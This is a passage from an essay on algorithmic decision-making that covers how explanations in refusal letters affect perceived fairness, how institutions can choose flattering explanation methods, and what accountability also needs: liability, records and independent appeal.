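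Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, provide some. Their 4,250 German participants read official letters refusing a refugee's transfer, a nursery place and a place on a master's course. Each letter either bore an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reason, and the others gave one of four kinds. The table shows how far each kind raised ratings of fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with no reason:

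| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed "the applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The last two kinds of reason also reduced the gap in ratings between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points, from roughly half a point with the other letters. It makes sense to think better of an office that tells a mother the nurseries she chose are full if that is true, but participants had no way to check. The first sentence in the table also raised ratings, although any office could write it about any decision.

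Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves, in the style of official notices, instead of using an explanation tool, so their result applies more directly to written rationales than to lists of attributions. Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied in Shymanski and colleagues' pension study, so the benefit may depend on readers expecting reasons from a public office. Even so, an institution can make its decisions seem somewhat fairer without telling people anything they could use to challenge those decisions.

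### Explanations chosen by the party under scrutiny

In the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which Lima and colleagues adopt, an institution answers to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question and judge it. But a bank that picks the explanation method, the reference applicant and the number of factors to list decides what the forum will hear. Lima and colleagues point out that this gives designers exceptional power over what decision subjects learn. Explanations can make a biased model look acceptable. Developers may have a reason to want this, because people in the 2023 experiments blamed the developer more when the explanation revealed discrimination.

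An institution can still be held accountable for the explanation it chose if an auditor with access to the model can test that explanation. A bank caught giving an applicant a false reason may face a penalty. Without such an auditor, the applicant has to rely on what the bank says.

The bank also has to commit to its method before anyone complains. Otherwise, when methods disagree, it can pick the more flattering answer without saying anything false. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the method and the reference group in advance, or by running its own tests. Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants ask the model their own "what if" questions would also leave the bank less choice.

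Lima and colleagues prefer models that people can understand directly over explanations produced after the fact, because such models put more emphasis on the designers' part in the decision. Using these models would remove the choice of explanation method, but some conflict of interest would remain, since the designer still chooses what the model predicts and which data it uses. Lima and colleagues also warn against relying on victims to police the system. If a rejected job applicant has to prove discrimination from the explanations an employer sends her, the burden falls on someone who neither controls nor understands the algorithm.

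### What accountability needs beyond an explanation

Patients want a person to answer for decisions about them. "There has to be a physician behind it," said one man in a focus group for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians in that study accepted the responsibility but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when a system she barely controls fails. The named decision-maker therefore must have authority over the disputed part of the decision. In the refused loan example, Maria Keller qualifies because she set the cut-off and can reverse the refusal, but a loan officer who only passed on the score would not.

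Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways the law can settle in advance who pays for an AI's share of liability. A court could treat the AI like an employee, whose share passes to the employer, or like a product, as the EU will under strict liability rules for AI products released from 9 December 2026. Either approach would compensate victims regardless of whom a jury is inclined to blame.

Holding a decision-maker accountable also requires a stated standard, such as the bank's aim of protecting people from debts they can't repay. Without one, an applicant has nothing to judge Keller's cut-off against.

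Records let people check what the institution says. Lima and colleagues build on a proposal by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues to document the whole process, from the original decision to use an algorithm to any later investigation. The record should cover the human reviewers too. If radiologists or judges noted their opinions before seeing the output, an investigator could tell whether they had assessed the case themselves or just approved the output. Such notes would also make it harder to cite a score only when it agrees with a decision already made.

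Finally, the person affected needs to be able to appeal to someone independent. The bank's imagined letter invites the applicant to write to Keller, who would be reviewing her own cut-off. An applicant who thinks the cut-off is unreasonable needs to reach someone else who can order the bank to change it.
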